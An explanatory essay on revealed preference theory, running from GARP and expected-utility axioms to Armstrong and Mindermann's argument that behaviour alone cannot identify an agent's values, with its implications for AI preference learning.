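# Can Past Choices Reveal What a Decision Maker Values?

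## How are utilities inferred from choices?

Revealed preference is a method in economics and decision theory for inferring what people value from what they choose. Suppose a commuter can reach the office by bus for $3 or by train for $6, and takes the train. The usual inference is that the train, with everything that comes with it (a seat, a shorter walk, a better chance of arriving on time), is worth at least $3 more to this commuter than the bus. We can infer this without asking the commuter, as long as we know which option they took and which they turned down, and assume they took the one they considered better.

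One choice gives only one inequality between utilities, but with many choices an analyst can try to fit a utility function, a numerical scale of how much outcomes are worth to the decision maker. The analyst can then use it to predict what the person will do next or to choose on the person's behalf. How much of the scale can be inferred depends on the kind of choice. Ordinary purchases give at most a ranking of outcomes. Gambles with known odds also show how far apart outcomes are on the scale. Decision theorists hope to use gambles with unknown odds to infer the probabilities the person assigns as well.

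### Shopping baskets

Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938. According to course notes by the economist Alan Isaac, Samuelson hoped to free the theory of consumer behaviour "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" by using axioms only about what people buy at given prices. By 1947 he allowed that this approach and the utility approach could complement each other. Later economists have mostly stressed that axioms about demand and axioms about preference are equivalent, which brought utility back into the theory.

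Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) describe the basic step in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. A utility maximiser who buys bundle x when bundle y was cheaper reveals a preference for x over y. (A bundle is a list of quantities, so (1, 2) means one unit of the first good and two of the second.) Bundle x must be strictly better, because the buyer could have bought y and spent the change on something else. If the two bundles cost the same, x must be at least as good as y.

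That last clause holds only if there is always something worth spending the leftover money on. Economists call this non-satiation. Without it, the theory would rule nothing out because, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a constant utility function, which rates all bundles as equally good, fits any set of purchases.

Once non-satiation is in place, purchases can contradict each other. Take a buyer who makes two trips to the same shop:

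| Prices | Bundle bought | Cost of that bundle | Cost of the bundle bought on the other trip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 5 | 4 |
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 | 4 |

At prices (1, 2) the buyer spends 5 on (1, 2) when (2, 1) would have cost 4, so (1, 2) must have the higher utility. At prices (2, 1) the buyer spends 5 on (2, 1) when (1, 2) would have cost 4, so (2, 1) must have the higher utility. No utility function satisfies both conditions. This contradiction rules out only that the buyer maximised a single, fixed, non-satiated utility function both times. The buyer's tastes may have changed between trips, or the buyer may have misread the price tags.

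The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions of this kind in chains of any length. If a buyer's purchases reveal a preference for the first bundle over the second, the second over the third, and so on, GARP requires that the last bundle is not strictly revealed preferred to the first. A utility maximiser must satisfy GARP. Utility never rises along the chain, so a strict preference for the last bundle over the first would make the first bundle's utility greater than itself.

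Sydney Afriat proved the surprising converse in 1967. If a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP, then there is some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function under which every purchase was the best the buyer could afford. (Concave means, roughly, that extra units add less and less.) The proof comes with a recipe. For each purchase t, look for a number u(t) and a positive number λ(t) such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

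u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × [cost of bundle s at the prices of t − cost of bundle t at the prices of t].

u(t) is the utility of the bundle bought on trip t, and λ(t) is the utility of one more unit of money on that trip. For the contradictory buyer, the inequalities are u(2) ≤ u(1) − λ(1) and u(1) ≤ u(2) − λ(2). Adding them gives 0 ≤ −λ(1) − λ(2), which is impossible when λ(1) and λ(2) are positive. A computer can run the same check on a long record of purchases as a linear program.

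Suppose a consistent buyer chooses (3, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 3) at prices (2, 1). Each bundle cost 5 when chosen and would have cost 7 at the other prices, so the buyer could not have afforded either bundle when choosing the other. The inequalities become u(2) ≤ u(1) + 2λ(1) and u(1) ≤ u(2) + 2λ(2). If both λs are 1, the solutions include u(1) = u(2) = 0; u(1) = 0 with u(2) = 1; and u(1) = 1 with u(2) = 0. Afriat's recipe turns each solution into a full utility function that fits both choices. Under the first, the two bundles are equally good; under the second, (1, 3) is better; and under the third, (3, 1) is better. More generally, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that many different utility functions may be consistent with the same finite dataset.

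### Gambles with known odds

Even a record long enough to fix the whole ranking would be too little for choices that involve risk, since any numbers in the right order represent a ranking equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two even-odds gambles, one with prizes of utility 2 and 4 and the other with prizes of utility 0 and 5. The first gamble looks better because its average utility is 3, compared with 2.5 for the second. If the best prize is assigned 10 instead of 5, the ranking of the prizes stays the same, but the second gamble's average rises to 5 and it looks better than the first.

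Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, instead used gambles to build the utility scale. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The traveller chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. We adjust p until the traveller is indifferent between the two. If this happens at p = 3/4, and we assign Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1, the lottery has an expected utility of 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, so Bangkok also has utility 3/4.

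Other destinations go on the scale in the same way. If the traveller is indifferent between Dublin and a lottery with a 1/4 chance of Cardiff, Dublin has a utility of 1/4. The scale now also applies to choices the traveller has not yet faced. An even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam has a utility of 3/8, so the traveller should choose it over a guaranteed trip to Dublin.

The general rule is to value a lottery by its expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over lotteries fit this rule exactly when they satisfy four axioms. Completeness means the person can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Continuity means that for any three outcomes, some mixture of the best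 and the worst is as good as the one in between. Independence means that if A is at least as good as B, then replacing B with A inside a larger lottery never makes that lottery worse.

The inferred utilities are unique up to a positive affine transformation. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but once they are set, the traveller's choices determine every other utility. If Amsterdam is given 1 and Cardiff 5 instead of 0 and 1, Bangkok must be 4 instead of 0.75, because each new utility is 4 times the old one plus 1. Any other scale that fits the choices also has the form a × u + b, where u is the original utility and a is positive.

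Such a change preserves comparisons of differences in utility. The difference between Dublin and Bangkok is twice the difference between Bangkok and Cardiff on either scale. But the change alters ratios of utility levels, so Bangkok has three times Dublin's utility on the old scale and only twice on the new one. An analyst also can't use these utilities to compare how much two people value an option. One traveller may love Cardiff while another merely dislikes it less than the alternatives, though both make the same choices throughout.

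Real people sometimes make choices that no such scale can fit. The best-known example is Maurice Allais's, which the encyclopedia presents using a hundred numbered tickets. One option pays $2,400 on every ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the certain $2,400. But if tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing in both options, many of the same people switch to the option with the $2,500 prize. Under expected utility, tickets 35 to 100 shouldn't affect either choice, because in each choice both options pay the same on them. Both choices then depend only on whether someone prefers $2,400 on all of the first 34 tickets or $2,500 on 33 of them and nothing on the other. People who switch prefer the first in one case and the second in the other.

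### Gambles with unknown odds

Nobody prints the odds that the bus will be late. Leonard Savage's theory, published in 1954, covers choices like the commuter's by starting from states. A state is one complete way the uncertain facts could turn out, and an act is an option described by the outcome it gives in each state. "Take the bus" is then the act that gives a cheap, punctual trip if the traffic is light and a cheap, late one if it is heavy. The subjective expected utility of an act f is the sum, over the states, of the person's probability for the state times the utility of the outcome there:

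U(f) = P(s₁) × u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂) × u(f(s₂)) + …

Savage proved that if someone's preferences over acts satisfy certain axioms, then exactly one probability function fits them, together with a utility function that is unique up to a positive affine transformation. It therefore seems possible to infer both a person's beliefs and their values from their preferences.

If a person can win the same prize by betting on heads or on tails, a strict preference for the heads bet suggests that the person thinks heads more likely. One of Savage's axioms requires that the size of the prize make no difference to such comparisons. Another, State Neutrality, requires that the person rank outcomes the same way in every state. To turn these comparisons into numerical probabilities, Savage also needed events that can be split as finely as one likes, which repeated coin tosses supply. Ten tosses of a fair coin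 have 1,024 equally likely sequences. If a person would rather bet that a bus will be late than that one of 200 listed sequences will come up, but would rather bet on a list of 210 sequences than on the late bus, the person's probability for a late bus lies between about 0.195 and 0.205.

Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a shorter route in 1963. Bastianello and Vergopoulos (2023), in *About Subjective Probability*, describe its main idea as measuring subjective probabilities against objective ones. Anscombe and Aumann called a gamble on an uncertain state a horse lottery and a gamble with known odds a roulette lottery. To measure the commuter's probability of a late bus, we can offer a choice between $100 if the bus is late and $100 with probability q from a roulette wheel. The commuter's subjective probability is defined as the q that makes them indifferent between the two. Like Savage's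 theorem, the modern version of Anscombe and Aumann's gives a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

Knowing q lets us use the original choice to put a lower bound on how bad lateness is for the commuter. Suppose q is 0.2, the train is never late, punctuality is its only advantage over the bus, and the commuter's utility is proportional to money. If the commuter pays $3 extra to avoid a 0.2 chance of being late, then being late is at least as bad for them as losing $15, because $3 / 0.2 = $15.

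### What it means for choices to identify something

A quantity is identified when the data, together with the stated assumptions, fix it uniquely. It is underdetermined when more than one value fits.

Without the roulette wheel, the commuter's choice doesn't determine how much they dislike being late. Let p be the probability of a late bus and L the cost of lateness in dollars. Taking the train shows only that p × L is at least 3. If p is 0.1, L must be at least 30, but if p is 0.5, L must be at least 6. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, report the same difficulty in a well-known model of people who dislike unknown odds. Two of the model's parameters enter only as a product, so no number of such choices can identify them separately unless the analyst fixes one by convention.

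More observations can fill some gaps in what choices reveal, but not others. The consistent shopper's ranking of (3, 1) and (1, 3) was underdetermined only because the record was short, and offering the shopper both bundles at once would reveal it. When choices determine only a product, however, more observations of the same kind cannot separate its factors.

Whether choices identify a utility function also depends on the assumptions made. Richard Jeffrey's rival to Savage's theory drops the division into states, acts and outcomes. Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for it, but the resulting representation is generally less unique than Savage's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, two probability functions can fit the same preferences under Jeffrey's theory yet rank two propositions differently by probability. The standard method relies mainly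 on two assumptions.

### The two assumptions

The optimality assumption is that the chooser picked the best available option according to their own beliefs and utilities. The first step already relies on it, when "took the train" becomes "the train was worth at least as much". Echenique (2019), in *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory*, builds it into the definition of a rational dataset, which requires a utility function from the class under study that every observed choice maximises over the options the budget allowed. Every inequality in Afriat's recipe and every reading from the roulette wheel also depends on this assumption.

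The words "by the chooser's own beliefs" make the assumption weaker than it may sound, since a commuter who takes the train because of a false rumour about roadworks still satisfies it. The assumption fails if the commuter takes the train out of habit and would, on reflection, rather have had the $3. The analyst then derives a false inequality from the choice. The analyst also has to know what the options were. If the commuter had never heard of the bus, the analyst can't infer from the train trip how the commuter ranks the two.

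The separability assumption is that one can tell which part of a choice comes from probabilities and which from utilities. (This differs from "additively separable", which economists use to describe a utility function that is a sum of separate terms.) Machina and Schmeidler (1992), in *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability*, describe this separation as the goal of deriving probabilities from choice. Analysts rely on the assumption whenever they infer a probability from a bet. In Savage's formula, each state contributes a probability multiplied by a utility, and choices depend only on the sum of these products. To separate the probability from the utility, the analyst assumes that a given outcome has the same utility in every state.

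For the bet on the bus, this means that $100 is worth as much to the commuter when the bus is late as when it is on time. But the money might be worth more on a late day, when it would pay for a taxi. The commuter would then be keener on the bet than the probability alone warrants, and a q of 0.2 would overstate how likely the commuter thinks a late bus is.

Savage's defenders usually respond by describing outcomes more fully. In the encyclopedia's example, a person chooses between cocoa and lemonade for the weekend. Lemonade is better in hot weather, so the outcome should be "lemonade in hot weather", not just "lemonade". But Savage's theorem requires preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states, including one that gives the person lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. It is hard to see how anyone could have a preference about that, let alone reveal one by choosing.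 Without the assumption that people have all these preferences, or another assumption in its place, Savage's probabilities are not unique.

### What a consistency test establishes

Analysts observe a finite set of choices rather than preferences over every conceivable act, but they can apply GARP-style tests to those choices. Echenique surveys tests for subjective expected utility that use purchases of simple securities. Suppose one security pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, another pays $1 if it stays dry, and the investor is risk-averse. If the odds are known to be even, an investor who maximizes expected utility never buys more of the higher-priced security than of the lower-priced one. If the odds are unknown, a single purchase that breaks this pattern does not refute the theory, because the investor may think the higher-priced security is more likely to pay.

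Two purchases can refute the theory. Suppose the rain security costs 2 and the dry security costs 1, and the investor buys 3 of rain and 1 of dry. Giving up a little of the rain security would have bought twice as much of the dry one, which pays in the state where the investor was poorer. Declining that trade makes sense only if the investor thinks rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. Later, both securities cost 1, and the investor buys 4 of rain and 6 of dry. By the same reasoning, this purchase makes sense only if the investor thinks dry weather is at least as likely as rain, which contradicts the belief implied by the first purchase.

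No single probability fits both purchases. They still pass GARP, because the later bundle was far too expensive at the earlier prices for the choices to form a cycle. Echenique and Kota Saito's Strong Axiom of Revealed Subjective Expected Utility extends this reasoning to any number of purchases and states. A record of purchases satisfies the axiom exactly when some probabilities and some concave utility function fit it. Because the axiom tests expected utility and concavity together, an investor who enjoys risk could fail it and still maximise expected utility.

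People do much worse on this stronger test than on GARP. In *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019) had students in a laboratory and a general sample of American adults buy securities of this sort without knowing the odds. Most satisfied GARP, but the vast majority in both groups made choices inconsistent with subjective expected utility. They tended to buy less of the more expensive securities, as the theory predicts, but not consistently enough to satisfy it.

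Dembo and colleagues analysed a more demanding experiment, with three states and many different budgets, and found that only 20 of 154 subjects satisfied GARP perfectly. None satisfied expected utility with equal probabilities for the three states, and allowing unequal probabilities made little difference. The two studies' GARP results probably differ more because of the tests than because of the subjects, since each extra budget adds another chance for choices to form a cycle that violates GARP.

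Because perfect scores are rare, economists also measure how far a record is from passing, usually with Afriat's critical cost-efficiency index. They shrink every budget by the same proportion when judging what the buyer could have afforded, until the contradictions disappear. The index is the fraction of the budget that remains. For the contradictory buyer in the table it is 0.8, because once the budget of 5 shrinks to 4, the rejected bundle, which cost 4, is no longer strictly cheaper. One interpretation is that this buyer wastes up to a fifth of the money. In the experiment that Dembo and colleagues analysed, 28.6 percent of subjects scored above 0.9 on the version of the index for expected utility. However, Andrews notes that the index can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if one of the rejected bundles cost exactly as much as the chosen one.

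Andrews, who proposes using these tests on large language models, stresses that the axioms are both necessary and sufficient, so someone who passes would also pass any other test of the same standard on the same data. Andrews cites a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on the cost-efficiency index, better than human subjects in comparable designs, though the study used only two goods and relatively few budgets. But a model can satisfy every axiom of subjective expected utility and still have terrible probabilities, terrible utilities, or both.

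An investor in a desert town who is 95 percent sure of rain every day, and buys securities accordingly, will pass a test of whether choices are consistent with maximising expected utility. So will someone who has no view about the weather and habitually bets half the money on rain and half on dry weather. An expected utility maximiser would make the same purchases as this second investor if they gave rain a probability of one half and their utility was the logarithm of money. An analyst who saw only the purchases would therefore attribute that probability and that utility function to someone who had never considered either.

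## What can choices show if they may have been mistakes?

Suppose someone takes a drug that doctors know does not work. The AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans offer three explanations: the person wants the drug for its side effects (an unusual value), believes that it works (a false belief), or picked up the wrong pill (an error in carrying out a plan). Depending on which explanation is right, a helper might buy more of the drug, explain the evidence or label the bottles.

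The optimality assumption allows for false beliefs, so it excludes only the explanation that the person took the wrong pill. Without the assumption, all three explanations remain possible. Suppose we make a further observation by telling the person that the drug doesn't work, and they stop taking it. This suggests that they had falsely believed it worked. But someone who wanted the side effects might also stop, because they give in easily when people question their medicines. To exclude that explanation, we have to assume something about how this person turns values into actions.

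In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that behaviour alone cannot rule out any values if we assume nothing about how rational the decision maker is. The paper, published in 2018 by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, is about inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of AI that tries to infer people's goals from their actions.

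### Planners and rewards

In their model, a person faces various situations and takes one of a finite number of actions in each. (Computer scientists call these situations "states", but Savage uses that word differently.) The person's policy is the list of what they do in every situation. A reward function R serves as the utility function, assigning a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation.

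A planner p maps each reward function R to the policy that a person with those rewards would follow, so it includes all of the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner and a reward function compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that together they explain the policy.

Suppose a commuter takes the bus on dry mornings and the train on wet ones. One natural explanation is that the commuter hates waiting at a bus stop in the rain and chooses sensibly. This explanation combines a rational planner with a reward function that favours the train on wet mornings. Another is that the commuter overreacts to rain and would be better off, by their own standards, taking the cheaper bus every day. This explanation combines a biased planner with a reward function that always favours the bus.

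Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π from R. The proof uses a planner p that gives π whatever the reward function, so p(R) = π for every R. For the commuter, this planner gives the policy "bus if dry, train if wet" whatever the commuter values.

The proof is trivial, as they say themselves, but it means that the commuter's behaviour is compatible with loving trains, hating them or not caring either way. The behaviour does rule out some planners, such as one that chooses the bus every morning whatever the rewards. But any planner that produces the commuter's policy for at least one reward function remains possible.

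Behaviour becomes informative again if we fix the planner in advance, which is what the optimality assumption does.

### Three degenerate explanations

Some compatible pairs are absurd but very easy to construct. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three, which they call degenerate. For the commuter they look like this:

| Planner | Reward on dry mornings | Reward on wet mornings | How the planner works |
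| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indifferent | bus 0, train 0 | bus 0, train 0 | Bus if dry, train if wet, for any rewards |
| Greedy | bus 1, train 0 | bus 0, train 1 | Take the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | bus −1, train 0 | bus 0, train −1 | Take the action with the lowest immediate reward |

In the first explanation, the indifferent planner accounts for all of the commuter's behavior, and the commuter values nothing. In the second, the reward function accounts for the behavior by giving 1 to whatever the commuter does and 0 to everything else. The third reverses both the planner and the reward function of the second, so the commuter wants to avoid the bus on dry mornings and the train on wet ones, but does the opposite every time.

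These explanations imply incompatible ways to help. If the commuter's reward is zero everywhere, nothing the helper does matters. If the commuter is greedy, they already have the best possible commute and the helper should leave them alone. If they are anti-greedy, the helper should put them on the other vehicle every morning.

Sensible explanations can also be reversed. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then for any reward function R, −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, because the two minus signs cancel. So for every explanation in which someone pursues a goal fairly well, there is another that fits the same choices, in which they want the opposite and fail just as systematically.

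The first explanation resembles a constant utility function, which the theory of shopping baskets excludes by assuming non-satiation. *Revealed preferences for dynamically inconsistent models* (2023) notes that allowing total indifference would make any other model of choice untestable too. But non-satiation is an assumption about people, and excluding total indifference still leaves the greedy and anti-greedy explanations.

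### Why perfect knowledge of behaviour does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the analyst already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. The analyst can then predict every action and has nothing left to learn by watching. All the compatible pairs predict the same actions in every situation.

This problem is worse than the ambiguities already known in inverse reinforcement learning. One is that the zero and unit of the reward scale are arbitrary, which is harmless. Another is that a person may not have faced enough different situations, like the shopper who never had to choose between (3, 1) and (1, 3). If the person chooses optimally, the analyst can fix this by observing them in more environments. But observing more environments can't distinguish two pairs that give the same policy in every environment.

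The problem also shows up in the probabilities. To judge how strongly a policy supports a reward function, we need the probability of the policy given that reward function, which is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p),

where the sum runs over planners and P(p) is the prior probability of each planner. (I.e., how likely we thought it before seeing any behaviour.) Suppose the commuter is either rational or rain-shy, where a rain-shy person takes the train on wet mornings regardless and otherwise chooses rationally. If the commuter's rewards favour the train when it's wet and the bus when it's dry, both planners give the observed policy, so its probability is 1. If the rewards always favour the bus, only the rain-shy planner gives it. With a prior of 0.1 on rain-shyness, the policy is ten times as likely under the first reward function as under the second. With a prior of 0.8, it is only 1.25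 times as likely. The commuter's behaviour is the same in both calculations, and the strength of the evidence comes from the prior.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's claim that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. Behaviour is what someone does, while a reward function specifies what they should have done by their own standards.

Looking inside the person's head might not settle the matter. Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, imagines an agent whose entire program we know. It presses one button until an outsider presses X, then presses a second button, switching back if the outsider presses X again. Three readings fit everything we know about this agent. It may always want to press the first button, in which case X works like coercive brain surgery. It may always want to press the second, in which case X frees it from an annoying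 obligation. Or X may change which button it enjoys.

A more complicated mechanism can give better clues. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens, and Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. She wants opposite outcomes in the two cases, but calling is rational in both, given what she believes about Bob's hand.

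If we could see that Alice's brain was calculating odds from the cards rather than studying Bob's face, we would conclude that she was after the money. But first we would need to know which parts of her brain represent the cards, Bob and winning, and her decision to call can't show us that. In practice we would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this usually works among humans, but they think it works because we already make many assumptions about each other.

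### Half of the worst-case regret

A second result limits how well someone acting on the commuter's behalf can do by choosing a cautious policy, one meant to do tolerably well under every reward function. A policy's regret is the reward that the best policy would have earned minus the reward that the policy itself earns. For every policy, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

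Suppose an assistant has to book either a bus or a train, and the reward for each can be anything from −1 to 1. The worst mistake is to book the option worth −1 when the other is worth 1, which gives a regret of 2. An assistant who always books the same option risks this mistake. Tossing a coin gives an average reward of 0 in that case, so the expected regret is 1, and no other method guarantees less.

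The general proof starts with the reward function that has the largest gap between its best policy, which earns M, and its worst, which earns m. The assistant's policy earns v, so its regret is M − v. If all the rewards are reversed, the best policy earns −m and the assistant's earns −v, so its regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, which is the largest regret possible, so at least one is half of that or more.

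Armstrong and Mindermann took this bound from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017). *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* proved it for robots whose reward signal may be wrong. In the paper's example, a robot receives a high reward signal for standing in the shower. If that signal is corrupt, staying there may be a terrible idea. But if the robot leaves to bake cakes, the cake signal may be the corrupt one, and the shower may have been good. Everitt and colleagues say the result is unsurprising, because if any corruption is possible, the signal has no connection to the true reward. Likewise, if any planner is possible, behaviour has no connection to the true reward.

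*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 thesis, extends the result from absolute regret to the share of the attainable reward that a policy loses. In its example, an agent moves between two places, knowing that only one of them carries a reward but not which one. The agent can do no better than alternate between them, so it loses half of the reward it could have had.

These are worst-case results, and I wouldn't read them as forecasts. If the assistant sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that the commuter's rewards are the reverse of what they seem, and is otherwise sure of them, booking the apparent favourite has an expected regret of at most 0.002. But that probability is a prior over planners, which the assistant can't infer from the commuter's policy.

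### Why not choose the simplest explanation?

Computer scientists call results of this kind no-free-lunch theorems. Many hypotheses fit any finite data, so the usual remedy is to give more weight to the simpler ones, as Occam's razor recommends. The main contribution of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is an argument that a preference for simplicity doesn't rule out the degenerate explanations, even though they look contrived.

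They measure an object's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running a compatible pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few extra instructions turn a program for the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent planner, the instructions are "ignore the rewards and follow this policy" and "set all rewards to zero". The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest compatible pairs.

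For example, suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is a million bits long, and the extra instructions take 100 bits. Then the indifferent explanation takes at most 1,000,100 bits, and no other explanation can be much shorter than a million. A sensible explanation that took 1,010,000 bits would be far less probable under the usual simplicity prior, which halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit.

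Reversing the sensible explanation also creates a problem, because it adds only two minus signs. If those took 10 bits altogether, the reversed explanation would start with about a thousandth of the original's probability. But the number of bits depends on the programming language. In a language with a short instruction for minimising and a long one for maximising, the reversed explanation could be the shorter of the two.

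Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single character "0" and all its rivals are enormously long. Switching languages changes the complexity of any explanation by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Their result therefore covers only "reasonable" languages, in which it takes little code to run a planner, flip a sign or turn a policy into a planner. How to define a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. Still, an analyst who picked a language because it favoured the sensible explanation would already need to know that explanation.

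Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not help rule out the indifferent explanation, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours zero reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours a greedy planner. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would still allow a hybrid in which the commuter is indifferent on dry mornings and greedy on wet ones.

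### Is the sensible explanation really more complex?

The argument so far shows that degenerate explanations are nearly as simple as any explanation can be. It doesn't show that the sensible one is more complex, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. Their main reason is that a sensible explanation has to specify how large each bias is. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. A full account of someone's planner would have to explain why anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and specify how much it affects that person.

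They also argue that the policy doesn't contain this information, because people who see the same behaviour disagree about which parts are mistakes. Americans and Indians have explained the same actions in systematically different ways. People disagree about which answer to Allais's lottery problem is rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Despite centuries of trying, nobody has found a simple procedure for getting from behaviour to values.

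I find this part of the paper much less convincing than the theorems. The sensible explanation has to be more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour. Showing that it is complex isn't enough, because human behaviour is extremely complex too. If people really do pursue values with limited and biased minds, the shortest program for their behaviour could be one that describes those values and biases. The degenerate explanations would then have to contain the sensible one plus some extra instructions, so they would be slightly longer. The failure to find a simple procedure is weak evidence against this, since we haven't found a short program for human behaviour either.

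The shortest program for human behaviour might be a description of neurons, with nothing in it that looks like a planner and a reward function. To get values out of it, someone would have to decide which neural activity counts as pursuing a goal and which counts as a mistake.

Reviewers raised related doubts about the submitted draft in the reviews that NeurIPS (2018) published with the paper. One reviewer saw little novelty in the no-free-lunch theorem, given earlier work on corrupted rewards, and thought the simplicity argument was the real contribution. The same reviewer complained that the draft assumed, without justification, that judgements about bias remain complex even once we know the behaviour, and asked for limits on the size of the constants. The reviewer found the authors' later explanation of the assumption convincing and raised the score. Another reviewer objected that the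 paper makes strong claims about people without any experiment on people.

### Ruling out impossible people

A more basic objection from many readers is that nobody is anti-greedy. In the discussion under Armstrong's post, one commenter described going to the kitchen, picking up a knife and making a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves instead. The reversed explanations imply that the commenter wanted to stab themselves, and the zero-reward explanation implies that they didn't care. The commenter thought this one case was enough to reject all of these explanations, and that we have plenty of other natural assumptions to choose from.

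Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but a vast number of others remain, many simpler than the sensible one. He argued that adding examples until only the sensible one is left would amount to writing out the answer by hand. The commenter answered that each example removes a large share of the bad reward functions, not just one.

I think the commenter is right about that and the theorem still holds. The example works only because we already know the person preferred the sandwich. An anti-greedy person who wanted to be stabbed would have made the same sandwich. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of added knowledge a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about the planner or the rewards that we can't get from observation. The two sides disagree about how many normative assumptions we need and how hard they are to state, and the theorem doesn't settle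 either question.

General rules are harder to state than examples. Another commenter suggested requiring that the reward function be simple and that the person's behaviour promote it much better than random behaviour would, but then noticed that this rule tends to select simple by-products of what people do, such as increasing entropy. Someone replied that human activity might also, for reasons nobody yet understands, be making some kind of dystopia more likely than random activity would. The rule would then count the dystopia as something people want.

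The ambiguity can arise even without strange planners. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) discusses a population choosing between two goods. If everyone is rational, the choices imply that half the people would give up a lot of one good for a little of the other, while the other half would give up only a little. But the same choices also fit a population in which everyone has the same moderate tastes and half the people choose irrationally. A policy designed for two groups with opposite tastes could serve this second population badly. The paper concludes that judgements about welfare are "never only data-driven", because they depend on how the analyst interprets the choices.

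### Can psychology narrow the field?

An analyst could start from psychologists' decades of research on human error. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) considers how well this might work for a computer program that tries to learn what people want. Armstrong says the original result is neither irrelevant nor a form of radical scepticism. In the optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples, such as "this case of anchoring is a bias", teach the program roughly what a bias is. It can then learn the rest from psychology papers and novels, using them as information about people's values and errors.

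In the pessimistic scenario, a few examples aren't enough, because preferences and biases don form two distinct groups. Anchoring, a bias, may be more like a preference for chocolate than like hindsight bias. The program would then learn categories that fit the examples but misclassify other cases. Reading more psychology papers wouldn't necessarily help. A program that hasn't learned what a bias is could predict what psychologists write, as it predicts other behaviour, without using it as evidence about which choices are mistakes.

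A thought experiment in *Normative assumptions* shows that the same change in what a buyer will pay can look biased or reasonable, depending on the circumstances. If hearing a random number changes how much someone will pay for an item, we would call that a bias. If the same change happens because the seller insulted or complimented the buyer, it seems less clearly irrational. If the buyer also knows that the exchange will be broadcast to the world, paying less after an insult seems perfectly reasonable. Our judgments differ because we think that people care about their reputations and don't care about random numbers.

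We make such judgements constantly and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions, since the no-free-lunch theorem applies to people as much as to machines. Shared assumptions would explain why the problem seems so artificial in everyday life. But they could still be wrong, and people agree least where we most want help, as with the Allais problem.

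Some later researchers have looked for one general principle to replace a long list of biases. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept that simplicity can't exclude anti-rational people, and suggest assuming resource rationality instead, which means that people make good use of limited time and computing power. This assumption allows for mistakes, but only those that come from saving effort. It makes anti-greedy people very unlikely, because working out which action is worst takes as much effort as working out which is best. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also give more weight to choices that people made after longer deliberation.

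They say only that this "may avoid" the problem, and they don't offer a theorem to match Armstrong and Mindermann's. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered the idea and thought it extremely difficult to apply in practice. Resource rationality is also a normative assumption, and an analyst who adopts it still has to decide how heavily to count the effort of thinking. Take a commuter who pays $3 extra for the train out of habit. If reconsidering the route would take more than $3 worth of effort, keeping to the habit for one more trip is resource-rational even for someone who would slightly prefer to take the bus and keep the $3. If reconsidering would take almost no effort, the same trip is good evidence that the train is worth the extra $3 to them.

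## Which assumptions about error make preferences recoverable?

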